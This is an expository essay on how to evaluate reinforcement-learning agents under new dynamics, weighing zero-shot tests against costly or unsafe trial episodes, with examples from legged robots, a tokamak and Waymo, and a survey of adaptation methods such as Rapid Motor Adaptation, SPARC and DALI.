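### Rewards that only a laboratory can measure

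An agent that needs to see rewards also needs a way to measure them. Hu and colleagues note that a humanoid's speed over the ground and the external forces on it are easy to obtain in a simulator but difficult or impossible to measure with the robot's own sensors. Their robot walked on a treadmill, where even a motion-capture system would record a speed close to zero. They used readings from the force sensor and the tilt of the robot's torso to make the treadmill keep pace with the robot, then took the treadmill's speed as the robot's. This works well in the laboratory, but it can't be used where there is no treadmill, such as on an icy driveway.

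Even a simple success-or-failure signal takes work to produce. Telrandhe and Sharma needed three corrections before they could reliably detect with a camera whether a single cube was in a single tray. The camera's angle could make a cube in the tray appear to be outside it, or a cube passing over the tray appear to be inside.

When a robot's sensors fail, the reward can be missing or unreliable just when the robot has to adapt. Ada and Ugur (2024) consider this case in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns the new dynamics from state changes alone, so it does not use the reward to adapt. It needs one test rollout, where earlier work used 25, but that rollout still has to take place on the damaged robot.

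### Conditions that do not hold still

The formula for a lifetime assumes that every episode takes place in the same context. Outside a simulator, the evaluator often can't arrange that.

Some situations cannot be repeated for another trial. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to plan how a Swiss tokamak should reduce its plasma current at the end of a shot. The team tried the same plan in two shots at a higher current than before. In one of them, the machine lost power from a heating beam and the plasma developed an instability that was absent from the other. Both shots ended safely, but the operators could not reproduce that combination of faults for practice. Medical treatment has a similar problem, because a second course starts with a patient whom the first has already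 changed.

Other conditions change too quickly for a trial episode. A robot on a hiking trail may step from soil to loose rock in one stride, and Kumar and colleagues argue that it has to adapt within fractions of a second. By the time it had collected the four to eight minutes of data that the earlier method required, it could be on different terrain.

Slow drift is also a problem. Wang and colleagues warn that tokamaks drift from shot to shot, partly because the condition of the walls changes. Telrandhe and Sharma plan to randomise the order of their sessions because motors heat up, lighting shifts and parts wear. The trials themselves cause some of this drift. A motor gets hotter with use, so an arm may be measurably different after 20 trials.

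Conditions may also change because practice went well. Operators of a new tokamak start at a low current and then raise it. Wang and colleagues cite a campaign at JET in which about 15% more current raised the share of shots that disrupted from around 20% to around 50%, so experience at the lower current evidently didn't prevent this.

### Why the first episodes are the most dangerous

An agent can learn about new dynamics only by acting, so its first steps rely on a guess from training, and it may fall if the guess is wrong. Kumar and colleagues point out that methods that need a practice dataset face a circular problem, because the robot has to walk to collect the data and needs the data to walk safely. Hu and colleagues add that four-legged robots can often get through this stage because they are stable to begin with, whereas a humanoid risks falling if its initial performance falls short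 at all.

The Swiss tokamak experiment followed this pattern. Wang and colleagues had records of 311 earlier shots to learn from, but only five of those were in the demanding conditions that interested them. The first of their nine experimental shots reached its target current and energy but then disrupted, and the analysis exposed an old software fault. They used the next two shots to fix it. The fourth disrupted because the plan was very sensitive to a small error in the plasma's position. They then added such errors to the training simulation, and the last five shots all ended at low current and energy. Nine shots are few, and the engineers repaired software as well as retraining the model, so the improvement can't all be due to learning.

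In an invented example, a robot has a 40% chance of falling in its first trial, 20% in its second and 10% in its third. It falls 0.7 times on average over the three trials, and more than half of those falls happen in the first. Stopping after one trial would therefore prevent less damage than the two-thirds cut in episodes suggests.

The risk declines only if the agent learns. Telrandhe and Sharma's frozen placing policy did not improve with repetition. It succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts (62%) made straight after a failed one, compared with 60% overall. For an agent that does learn, trials without penalties encourage risks in the episodes where it knows least. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that adapt using their observed history while their weights stay fixed. According to the paper, researchers have long overlooked whether these agents explore safely at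 test time.

### A price or a limit

Ball and colleagues put "practical" and "safe" side by side, but the two words call for different decisions. If practice is impractical, it has a price, and an evaluator can compare that price with the later gain. Telrandhe and Sharma write the comparison as a sum. From the benefit of an attempt, they subtract

λ_t · t + λ_d · d + λ_h · h

where t is the time taken, d the joint movement and h the number of human interventions. The weights λ state how much the operator cares about each. A large enough benefit can outweigh any of these costs, and the operator can spread them over all the later episodes that profit from the practice.

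If practice is unsafe, the natural approach is to maximize return under the constraint that the chance of serious harm stays below some level. Adding a weight for injuries to the sum above would be a mistake, because a large enough gain elsewhere would then justify any number of them. If each trial has an independent probability p of causing serious harm, the probability of at least one such event over K trials is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 20 trials carry an 18% risk. An operator who accepts no more than 5% in total can allow five trials, however much the agent would gain from a sixth. The true allowance may be smaller, since the first trials are usually the riskiest.

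California applied a limit of this kind to Waymo. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That average is a strong argument for robotaxis in general, but it did not prevent the ban. The order also covers driverless testing, so Waymo can no longer practice unsupervised on those freeways. It continues to test there with trained specialists at the wheel, which makes the trials expensive but allowed. Other forms of protected practice can also make forbidden trials possible at a higher cost.

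Whether a failed trial only uses up resources or also counts against a limit can depend on the machine. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the Swiss tokamak, a disruption used up a scarce shot and required some analysis. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* that ITER has to keep disruptions below 1% of shots at full power. At that rate, the two disruptions early in the Swiss experiment would use up the allowance for 200 shots. Liu and colleagues conclude that ITER must strictly avoid disruptive shots. Lehnen's plan is somewhat more permissive, because the permitted rate falls to around 1% only as current and energy rise. If ITER's operators can tolerate any practice failures, they can do so early and at low power, where the lessons may transfer least well.

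Papers on zero-shot transfer often use "unsafe" without saying which of these they mean. For the cube-moving arm, another trial takes well under a minute and perhaps a walk across the room, so an evaluator who ruled it out as unsafe would lose information that is easy to get. It helps to consider the consequences of the worst plausible trial. An evaluator can weigh a repair bill or a lost afternoon against the value of the trial, but not an injury to a road worker.

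### The first deployment is also a trial

One objection is that skipping trials doesn't remove the risk of a first episode, since that is still when a policy deployed zero-shot has the least information about the dynamics. The robot in the invented example would have the same 40% chance of falling if the evaluator skipped practice and sent it straight to work. A fall in service might even do more harm, because it may happen on a staircase with a customer below, while a practice fall can happen on a mat with an engineer nearby.

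Defenders of zero-shot evaluation can accept that and still reply that a zero-shot plan includes no further failures for the sake of learning. Under K = 2, the operator agrees in advance to two episodes in which a fall is acceptable. Under K = 0 and H = 1, the operator still risks an accident but has not set aside any episodes for failure.

The reply is stronger if the evaluator has measured first episodes somewhere that can tolerate failure. Liu and colleagues did this for tokamak disruption warnings. ITER will start with no disruption data of its own, so they used J-TEXT, a Chinese tokamak, to stand in for a reactor where the experiment would be too risky. They trained a predictor without any real disruption data from J-TEXT, using mainly data from EAST, another Chinese tokamak, plus simulated J-TEXT signals. When tested on 1,596 real J-TEXT shots, the predictor gave accurate early warnings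 57% of the time, up from 50% without the simulated signals.

That figure is far too low for a machine that has to keep disruptions below 1%, whether or not trial episodes are allowed. If they are banned, the first-episode score is the right thing to measure, but it may still show that the system isn't ready to deploy.

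## When trial episodes are worth their cost

A first-episode score can't show whether half an hour of practice would make a machine ready to deploy, and an operator who rules out trials will never find out. The case for allowing trials is strong where they are merely expensive.

Many deployments are long. A robot that carries the same 15 kg load through the same building for a year walks thousands of episodes, so its owner has little reason to judge it by the first. Some dynamics are also hard to prepare for in a simulator. When Dai and colleagues widened the training range of their two-legged robot to cover both the load and the slippery floor, they got the policy that walked on its knees. Only data from the changed environment can show how the simulator is wrong, so an evaluator who forbids trial episodes discards the most relevant data available.

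Dai and colleagues compared that policy with four others in a simulated version of their tests. Two of the five used about 30 minutes of data from the changed conditions:

| Approach | Data from the changed conditions | Success with the load | Success on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | None | 3% | 54% |
| Wider training range | None | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptation within the episode | The current episode only | 70% | 95% |
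| Simulator with fitted mass and friction | 30 minutes | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model of the dynamics | 30 minutes | 97% | 99% |

The third approach is Kumar and colleagues' method. The fourth could adjust only a mass and a friction coefficient, and it estimated the friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25.

Evaluators should measure the gain from practice against the best method that does without it, because the gain depends heavily on the alternative. Under the load, the practised policy, which uses the learned model, has a success rate 94 percentage points higher than the original policy's but only 27 points higher than that of the policy that adapts as it walks. On the slippery floor, its lead over the adaptive policy shrinks to four points. The practised policy also used a third less power than the adaptive one under the load.

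### A break-even rule

Suppose an agent earns V per episode without practice and V + D with it, and N more episodes will follow under the same dynamics. Practice then adds N·D in total. Each trial has a certain cost c, for staff, time and wear, and a probability p of a failure that costs L, so it costs c + pL on average. With K trials, practice pays when

N·D > K(c + pL)

as long as all the amounts are in the same unit, such as dollars. Take K = 2, c = 50, p = 0.05 and D = 20. If a failure costs 2,000, each trial costs 50 + 100 = 150 on average and the two together cost 300, so practice pays if more than 15 episodes follow. If a failure costs 20,000, the two trials cost 2,100, and it takes more than 105 later episodes to recover that.

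These figures keep D at 20 in both cases. That is reasonable if practice makes the robot faster, but D grows with L if practice makes it fall less often. Cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth 20 per episode when a failure costs 2,000 and 200 when it costs 20,000. At the higher cost, practice would recover its cost after 11 later episodes instead of 106. Expensive failures are therefore a reason to practise if the robot would otherwise keep failing in service.

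Applying the rule to each trial separately also helps. Suppose a failure lowers the return by 2,000, the first trial adds 15 to every later return, and the second adds another 5. The first trial breaks even after 10 later episodes and the second after 30. In a deployment of 20 episodes, one trial gives a net gain of 150 and two give 100.

N includes only the episodes in which what the robot learned from its trials still applies. It can be very large if a hundred identical robots share what one of them learned, but it is close to one for a robot whose load changes on every trip.

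### Where the rule breaks down

In the rule, L is a bill that someone pays before work continues. If a failure destroys a machine that nobody can replace, there is no later work. With p = 0.05, the machine survives two trials about 90% of the time, so practice has to raise the return per episode by about 11% merely to offset the risk of losing it. A longer deployment doesn't help, because the potential loss grows along with the gain. (This assumes that the machine would be safe without practice, which may be untrue in unfamiliar conditions.)

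When trials could harm third parties, a limit on that harm should be set before weighing gains against losses, because the operator receives the gain, N·D, while bystanders bear part of the expected loss, pL. The rule can then help choose among the trials that the limit allows.

More often, the difficulty is that p is unknown, especially under untested dynamics. Even twenty trials without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure probability as high as 14%. At L = 20,000, that probability would raise the break-even point from 105 later episodes to about 283. Learning this much would also take 20 trials, when the plan was to run two. Experience with similar machines can help estimate p with fewer trials, though imperfectly.

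### What practice on real machines has cost

In two projects from 2022, four-legged robots learned to walk with an hour or less of real-world training. The robot in *A Walk in the Park* needed fewer than 20,000 samples, or about 17 minutes of data, and took 20 minutes in total with resets and other delays. It also learned on memory foam, where it spent the first five minutes getting out of the dip it had sunk into. The robot in *DayDreamer* started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour, with no resets.

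More recent work often starts from a policy trained in simulation and improves it on the real robot. Hu and colleagues doubled the walking speed of their small humanoid with 20 minutes of real training. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) improved a four-legged robot's jump in 60 minutes. They froze the trained network and learned only a small correction to each layer, which cut the number of adjustable values by about 99%. A separate recovery policy took control whenever the robot was about to tilt too far. The average reward rose from −19 to −7, but it stalled near −15 when they retrained the whole network with the same recovery policy.

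Daneshmand and colleagues' failure counts are harder to interpret. Their table gives an average of two failures while learning to jump, against 69 for full retraining without protection, but elsewhere they write that their method had none. They also don't make clear whether the counts come from the robot or a simulator. The large reduction is plausible, but an evaluator shouldn't use these figures to estimate p.

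Real rollouts can also be used to correct the simulator, so that most of the practice happens there. *ASAP* (2025) describes how to do this for a humanoid. Researchers replay the robot's recorded actions in simulation, where the motion drifts from the real path. They then train a second policy to adjust each action so that the simulated motion matches the recording, and build these adjustments into the simulator. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) presents a version that needs no motion-capture cameras, which would suit practice outside a laboratory. However, the tests it covers are from one simulator to another.

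For this kind of practice, the variety of the data matters as much as the quantity. Dai and colleagues held the data at 40,000 transitions and varied how many policies had collected them. The retrained robot reached a normalized return of 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50, and 0.90 with 320. A model that had seen only one good gait predicted stable walking for a policy that collapsed immediately. For the 30 minutes on the real robot, the researchers therefore used the finished policy, nearly finished versions of it, and versions with moderate noise in their actions, a mix they expected to keep the robot controllable. They don't report how often the robot fell during this time, and they name safer data collection as future work.

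A less demanding approach avoids walking trials. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), the real robot moves its legs in the air, an optimizer adjusts the simulator until the simulated movements match the real ones, and the policy trained in that simulator then runs directly on the robot. This can reveal a weak motor but gives no information about the floor, because the feet never touch it.

Falls are the main reason to doubt that a few minutes of trial data are cheap. *STRIDE* (2026), which presents a method for teaching humanoids to walk, limited each run to 83 minutes of data from a single robot and counted the falls. The method cut the average from over 2,000 to 440. Even at $10 per fall, 440 falls would cost $4,400, and a large humanoid might not survive the first few. But 99% of the falls came before the robot could walk, so starting with a competent policy should avoid most of them.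 That advantage disappears if the new dynamics make the robot fall again, as Dai and colleagues' robot did under a 15 kg load.

Some methods need many hours of training. The simulated training runs in *SafeExplorer* (2026), which uses a recovery policy to interrupt dangerous behaviour, would take 44 to 111 hours on a real robot. Training the recovery policy for a four-legged robot would take another 28 hours, and the first half of that training involved 5,469 simulated falls.

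Improving a simulation can also take less human time than collecting more real data. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people needed about two working days to record 200 demonstrations of a robot opening a drawer. A robot trained on 20 demonstrations plus simulation did better than one trained on the 200. The simulator took a day to build, but it served four tasks, and the remaining 11 hours of computation ran unattended.

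### Transferring exploration from simulation

Trial episodes teach an agent little if they never reach the situations where the simulator is wrong. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose that the agent learn how to explore in the simulator, then learn the task itself in the real environment.

A known result limits the loss from direct transfer, in which the best policy from the simulator is used directly in the real environment. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any outcome of a single action. The transferred policy then loses at most 2T²ε compared with the best real policy. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 20 out of a possible 100. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, which is more than the agent could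 earn in total, so it guarantees nothing.

Direct transfer may still work in that case, but Wagenmaker and colleagues construct an example where it fails and ordinary practice doesn't fix it. The agent chooses between two actions at every step. The simulator and reality differ only in what happens after one state near the end, and the agent reaches that state only by choosing the first action every time. This route is the best available in reality but a poor one in the simulator, so the best policy there always chooses the second action. An agent that chooses at random needs 19 correct choices in a row in a 20-step episode, which happens about once in 524,000 episodes. The transferred policy is even less likely to find the route, because it favors the second action at every step.

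A policy trained to visit hard-to-reach states has no such trouble, since the simulator is accurate all the way to the state that matters. The full procedure has four steps:

1. In the simulator, train a set of policies that between them reach every kind of situation.
2. In the real environment, run one of these policies up to some step and then act at random for the rest of the episode. Repeat this for half of the available episodes, varying the policy and the step.
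3. Use the data to compute a new policy for the task.
4. Spend the remaining episodes comparing the new policy with the simulator's best policy, and keep whichever scores higher.

The random actions in step 2 are necessary because two environments can be ε-close and still differ in which states are informative. The exploring policies may therefore stop just short of the informative states.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the number of real episodes then grows polynomially with the length of the task, whereas direct transfer with random exploration can need exponentially many. The proof assumes that the simulator is fairly accurate, that some policy can reach every relevant situation in it, and that both environments have a simple mathematical structure. The bound is far too loose for choosing K because it contains the factor T¹⁶, which is ten quadrillion for an episode of ten steps.

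Their experiment on a real robot arm is more encouraging. The arm had to push a puck to the edge of a table, and the policy trained in simulation failed at first, even though its training had included varied friction. In further training on the real arm, all six runs failed when only that policy collected data, and all six succeeded when 15 exploring policies collected data as well. But nothing in the method steers exploration away from damage, which is acceptable when the worst outcome is a misplaced puck but would be reckless with a heavy humanoid.

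### Cautious adaptation

An experienced driver in a rental car starts slowly and takes wide turns until the car feels familiar. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, use this comparison to introduce CARL, a method that makes trial episodes less dangerous:

1. In simulators with varied hidden settings, the agent trains several neural networks to predict the next state and whether it will be catastrophic. The networks don't receive the settings, so their predictions cover a range of possibilities.
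2. In the test environment, the agent considers many sequences of actions and predicts a range of outcomes for each.
3. It scores each sequence pessimistically. One version of CARL counts only the worse half of the predicted returns. The other takes the average return and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of networks predicting a catastrophe.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, updates the networks with the result and plans again.

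As the agent collects data, its range of predictions narrows and it can act more boldly. Zhang and colleagues trained the agent on simulated cars of different widths, then gave it ten episodes with a car twice as wide as any in training. Only the version with the catastrophe penalty turned the corner, by driving slowly and swinging wide. The other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode.

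CARL does not guarantee safety, and it depends on training conditions that vary enough for its networks to predict danger in a new one. In a pole-balancing task with training lengths of 0.4 to 0.8, nearly every method failed in every episode at a length of 1.5, and CARL only delayed the failures. Zhang and colleagues also report the best return among the ten episodes, but no setting of K and H describes choosing an episode after the fact. Their separate count of catastrophes is more useful for estimating p.

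### Shields that adapt to inferred parameters

A shield is a filter between the policy and the motors that replaces actions likely to be unsafe. An ordinary shield relies on a fixed model of the dynamics, so a change in friction can make it wrong. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, update the model during the episode:

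1. Before deployment, a neural network learns a set of basic functions from recorded data. A weighted sum of these functions can approximate the dynamics in many different contexts.
2. During the episode, the agent finds the weights that best fit its recent transitions. The policy receives these weights as an estimate of the context.
3. Near a hazard, the policy proposes several actions and the shield predicts the result of each.
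4. The shield subtracts a safety margin, which it sets according to how wrong its recent predictions have been. It then picks one of the best actions that still avoid the hazard, or the least bad one if none does.

In their experiments with this method, Kwon and colleagues set the margin to cover the prediction error 98% of the time. If it does, and if a safe action is always available, violations provably occur on at most 2% of steps in the long run. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, that still allows an average of one violation per second. That may be tolerable if a violation means passing too close to a box, but not if it means falling over. The bound also applies only to the long-run average, so it guarantees little about the first few steps, when the agent has the least data.

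The shield needs no trial episodes, so an evaluator can use it in a zero-shot test or during practice to lower p. In simulated navigation tasks, it kept violations low with gravity, mass and friction outside the training range. Kwon and colleagues haven't tested it on a physical robot, and they warn that its guarantees could create "false confidence" in conditions that the recorded data cover poorly.

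### Supervised practice in a test area

Physical protection mainly reduces L, because the robot can still fail but each failure does less damage. For example, Hu and colleagues used a robot arm to hold up their humanoid. The arm carries part of the humanoid's weight at first, then lowers by two centimetres over 50,000 steps until the humanoid supports itself almost entirely.

Hu and colleagues also limited how much had to be learned on the real robot. In simulation, they trained a policy that takes a short vector describing the physics as input, then searched for one vector that worked acceptably across 1,000 simulated environments. On the real robot, they froze the policy and adjusted only the vector, so the robot began practice with a usable gait and they had few values to tune.

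Liu reduces supervision differently, using software and a single demonstration to correct a robot arm. In tests with a fixed starting position, the software stops correcting once the arm completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, because continued correction might keep the arm from ever improving on the demonstration.

A good harness can keep a robot from breaking, but what the robot learns in it may not apply elsewhere. Ropes and a treadmill change the dynamics, and a laboratory floor may have more grip than the floor where the robot will work. The measurement episodes should therefore run without the harness, on the real floor if possible.

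Trials are easier to justify for software agents, because a test copy of an app can behave exactly like the original. In *CoAdapt-GUI*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) let a phone-operating agent practise in unfamiliar apps, with controlled resets between attempts. They then froze the agent and tested it on types of task it hadn't practised, and its success rate rose from 38.6% to 52.9%. With c and L this small, even a short deployment could justify many trials.

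### Single-life reinforcement learning

Sometimes an agent has no test area and only one attempt. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, give the example of a robot that has to retrieve an object from a collapsed building. It may know the building from before the disaster, but it has to deal with the rubble in one run, without resets or human help. They call this single-life reinforcement learning. It is a zero-shot test, with K = 0 and H = 1, but the episode is long enough for the agent to retrain its policy as it acts.

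The main danger is that the agent drifts into unfamiliar situations and stays there, since its old estimates of which states are good no longer hold. Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE, trains a network to distinguish states in the agent's earlier data from those in the current run, with more weight on earlier states that were close to success. To draw the agent back to familiar states, QWALE gives it extra reward when its current state resembles the earlier ones, especially those close to success.

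In one test, an agent using QWALE had to cross a plane in a strong wind that was absent from its training. It succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, while ordinary retraining succeeded in one. Half of the QWALE runs finished within about 1,700 steps, or about 34 seconds for a robot making 50 decisions per second. The limit was 200,000 steps, which would take the same robot more than an hour. A 20-second limit would miss some of the successes.

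Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee of success, and they assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. They modified one simulated robot so that it could get up after flipping over. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) proves that ergodic agents, whose long-run experience doesn't depend on where they started, can learn as well in one continuous run as in many episodes. The proof doesn't cover a robot that can break permanently, because such a robot isn't ergodic.

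Recovery depends on the machine as well as the algorithm. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) notes that many methods for learning without resets also teach the robot the reverse of its task, so that it can restore the starting position itself. The four-legged robot in *DayDreamer* could roll off its back, so its run didn't stop when it ended up there. A large humanoid that breaks its motors in its first fall can't recover, so a single-life score from a simulator where it always gets up again would be misleading.

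## What each kind of transfer method needs from the test environment

A trial episode helps only an agent that can use it. Some agents finish learning before the test begins, some adapt within a few steps, and some need several complete episodes before they can improve. They also differ in whether they need rewards or recorded data from the test environment. Knowing how a method works is usually enough to predict what it will do with a given K and H.

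### Robust policies

Domain randomization produces a robust policy. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a context c from a chosen range, and the policy doesn't receive it. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average return over the whole range:

maximize E_c [ J_c(π) ]

where J_c(π) is the expected return of π in context c. In its simplest form, the policy takes only the current state as input. It needs nothing from the test environment, and it is as good on its first step as it will ever be, so trial episodes are wasted on it.

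All the requirements apply to the training stage. Engineers need a simulator with adjustable physics and a range of settings that covers the conditions the robot will meet. A high average return can hide failures. If 2% of the simulated floors are oily, a policy that falls on all of them loses only about 2% of its average return.

A robust policy can still cope with many unseen dynamics without identifying them. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator with about 500 cars. They ranked the cars by how unusual their mass, size, drive train and other features were, trained on the most typical 80% and tested on the rest. A policy that saw only the current observation, and so had no means of identifying the car, finished a lap with 95% of the unseen cars on one track and 82% on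 the 25 km Nürburgring.

Giving such a policy a memory of recent observations and actions lets it identify the car in principle, but memory doesn't always help. Adding it to the same training raised the Nürburgring figure to 87% and lowered the other to 93%. For a simulated two-legged robot, memory cut the average return in out-of-range winds from 2,496 to 1,535. Other methods therefore train the agent specifically to estimate the context.

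### Augmented World Models

Ball and colleagues start with less than most. They have recorded data from a single environment and no simulator whose physics they can adjust, so they create the variety artificially:

1. They train several neural networks on the recordings to predict the next state and the reward. Together these networks form a world model, a learned simulator.
2. The policy practises inside the world model. It loses reward where the networks are uncertain, which discourages it from exploiting their errors. This part comes from an earlier method called MOPO.
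3. For each transition from s to s′, they compute the change δ = s′ − s and draw a vector z with one random factor for each state variable. They then replace the next state with s + z·δ, multiplying each variable's change by its own factor.
4. The policy receives z as an extra input.

Suppose a push increases the robot's speed by 0.2 m/s in the recordings. With a factor of 0.5, the increase is 0.1 m/s, as if the robot were heavier, and with a factor of 1.5, it is 0.3 m/s. Because the policy receives the factor as input, it can learn to push harder when pushes have less effect.

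Ball and colleagues tried two other ways of varying the data, but scaling the change from s to s′ worked best. Multiplying both s and s′ by the same factors changed what the agent observed more than how it moved, and made performance under new dynamics worse. Multiplying only s′ helped, but made the size of the disturbance depend on the size of the state variable.

At test time nobody knows z. After each step the agent could divide the actual change by the change δ̂ that the world model predicted, but by then it has already acted, and the ratio may be different in the next state. It therefore fits a second, much simpler model during the episode:

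1. The agent starts with every factor set to 1, which amounts to assuming the recorded dynamics.
2. It acts, then stores the state and the change that followed.
3. It refits a linear model that predicts the change from the state, using all the data from this episode.
4. For the next state, it divides the linear model's prediction by the world model's prediction. The result is the new estimate of z, which goes to the policy.

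A linear model is crude, but in these tests it fitted the new dynamics well in under 100 steps. The procedure uses no rewards and no earlier episodes.

The main tests varied mass and joint damping in two simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had seven settings of each, from 0.25 to 1.75 times the original, for 49 combinations. Walker2d had five settings of each, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original, for 25. Both grids include the original dynamics. With the "mixed" set of recordings, the average return rose from 3,447 with MOPO to 3,948 on HalfCheetah (15%), and from 946 to 1,317 on Walker2d. The gain depended heavily on the recordings. On HalfCheetah, the return barely improved with the "medium" set, from 2,954 to 2,967, but rose from 1,590 to 2,885 with the "medium-expert" set.

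On the mixed HalfCheetah data, adapting during the test by estimating z added only about 80 points on average compared with leaving every factor at 1, so roughly five-sixths of the 501-point gain came from the more varied training.

Estimating z lowered the agent's score in two cases. When HalfCheetah's limbs were enlarged, the agent scored 5,194 with the default factors and 4,968 with the learned ones. With smaller limbs, the scores were 5,488 and 5,263. All four scores beat MOPO's. Ball and colleagues suggest that no scaling of the changes can reproduce a different body shape, or that a linear model can't capture it. On a four-legged robot with two crippled legs, the default factors gave no benefit over MOPO (697 against 700), but the learned ones raised the score to 795. An evaluation of any method like this should include a run with the context estimate switched off, to test whether the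 adaptation helps.

The method can also adapt when the dynamics change within an episode. After 500 steps, the researchers cut HalfCheetah's mass by a quarter and its damping by half. The MOPO agent kept applying the same force and fell forward. The adapting agent also got worse at first, but then did better than before the change because it made use of the lighter body.

### Choosing a policy after four steps

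Some agents need even less data. The agent in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) observes the test environment for at most four steps and then commits to a policy for the rest of the episode.

Its training begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a separate policy for each training environment. The researchers then run all of these policies in all of the environments, including those they don't suit. One network summarizes each environment as a short vector d, and another summarizes each policy as a vector p. A third learns to predict the return of any policy in any environment:

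predicted return = pᵀ A(s_0, d) p

where A is a matrix that depends on the starting state and the environment. During the test, one of the existing policies acts for the first few steps, and the agent computes d from the resulting transitions. A standard matrix calculation then gives the p with the highest predicted return, and a decoder network turns p into actions. None of this requires rewards or further interaction.

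The method beat MAML and RL² in most of the unseen environments in a test that scored a single episode, which suits its design. Four steps were enough partly because the hidden context in three of the four tasks was just a single angle, such as the wind direction. The agent also chooses only once, so it couldn't respond if the wind changed direction halfway through.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation and SPARC

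Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method Kumar and colleagues used on their four-legged robot, relies on the simulator's context being known during training. In the first of two phases, an encoder compresses the true context into a vector e, and reinforcement learning trains a policy that receives both the state and e. The researchers then freeze this policy. In the second phase, another network learns an estimate ê from recent observations and actions alone, by minimizing the squared error (e − ê)². The deployed robot uses only ê, which it updates as it moves, so it needs a short stretch of movement in the test environment but no rewards.

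With two phases, engineers must choose one saved version of the first policy to freeze, and a bad choice limits everything after it. SPARC, the method Grooten and colleagues propose, removes this choice by training both parts at once, although the history network then has to match an encoder that keeps changing. The policy that relies on the estimate also collects the training data, so it experiences the consequences of its own errors before deployment.

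The table shows the share of unseen cars with which each agent finished a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Track | Robust policy | Robust policy with memory | Rapid Motor Adaptation | SPARC | Policy given the true context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 95% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Nürburgring | 82% | 87% | 78% | 89% | 90% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

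SPARC finished the most laps overall among the agents without access to the true context, but its advantage in speed is less clear. It had the best average lap time on Grand Valley and the Nürburgring, but on the Nürburgring its margin over the policy with memory was far smaller than the variation between training runs. On the rallycross track, the plain robust policy was slightly faster.

Knowing the exact car helped the policy in the last column with familiar cars, where it was the fastest on every track. It did surprisingly badly with unusual cars, probably because it received numbers far outside those it had trained on. A description can also leave out relevant information. After a game update changed the simulator's physics, which the car's description didn't cover, the policy with the true context failed with around 10% of unseen cars and SPARC with fewer than 5%.

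The benefit of estimating the context also varied between simulated robots. In winds beyond the training range, SPARC had an average return of 10,018 on HalfCheetah, against 5,725 for the robust policy. On Walker2d, their returns were nearly the same, at 2,528 for SPARC and 2,496 for the robust policy.

### DALI

Rapid Motor Adaptation and SPARC need the true context during training. Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination (DALI), from Röder and colleagues, does without it. Its encoder reads a window of recent observations and actions and outputs a context estimate ĉ_t. A second network f has to predict the next observation o_{t+1} from the current observation, the action and this estimate, and training minimizes the average of

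‖ o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t, ĉ_t) ‖²

When the same push in the same position has different results under different gravity, f can predict the result only if ĉ_t contains information about gravity. The encoder therefore learns to include this information in ĉ_t, even though the training data has no gravity labels.

DALI adds this encoder to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. DreamerV3 already has a memory, but it has to hold positions, velocities and noise as well as the context, and it may take most of an episode to work out the context. Röder and colleagues prove that a short window can be enough. The window's length grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so reducing the missing information about the context from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the length.

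The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour reveals differences between contexts. A robot that stands still on ice learns nothing about friction, however long its window. In practice, DALI's largest improvement over agents that ignore the context was 96.4%. When the test dynamics were out of range, DALI also often beat agents that received the true context, as SPARC did on two of the three tracks.

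### Sampling a guess or acting on the uncertainty

The agents described so far act on a single best estimate of the context. An agent can instead keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible contexts, and use it in one of two main ways.

PEARL, a meta-reinforcement learning method, uses posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible context from its belief and acts for the whole episode as though that context were correct. It then updates the belief with the new transitions, including their rewards. The belief narrows over successive episodes until almost every draw is close to the true context. In the first episode, however, the agent can draw only from its training distribution.

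Beck and colleagues illustrate the weakness of posterior sampling with a robot cook looking for a stove somewhere along a curved counter. The best strategy is to walk along the counter until the stove appears. A robot that uses posterior sampling instead picks one spot, goes there, and can't try another until the next episode. It never searches along the counter because it acts as if it already knew where the stove was.

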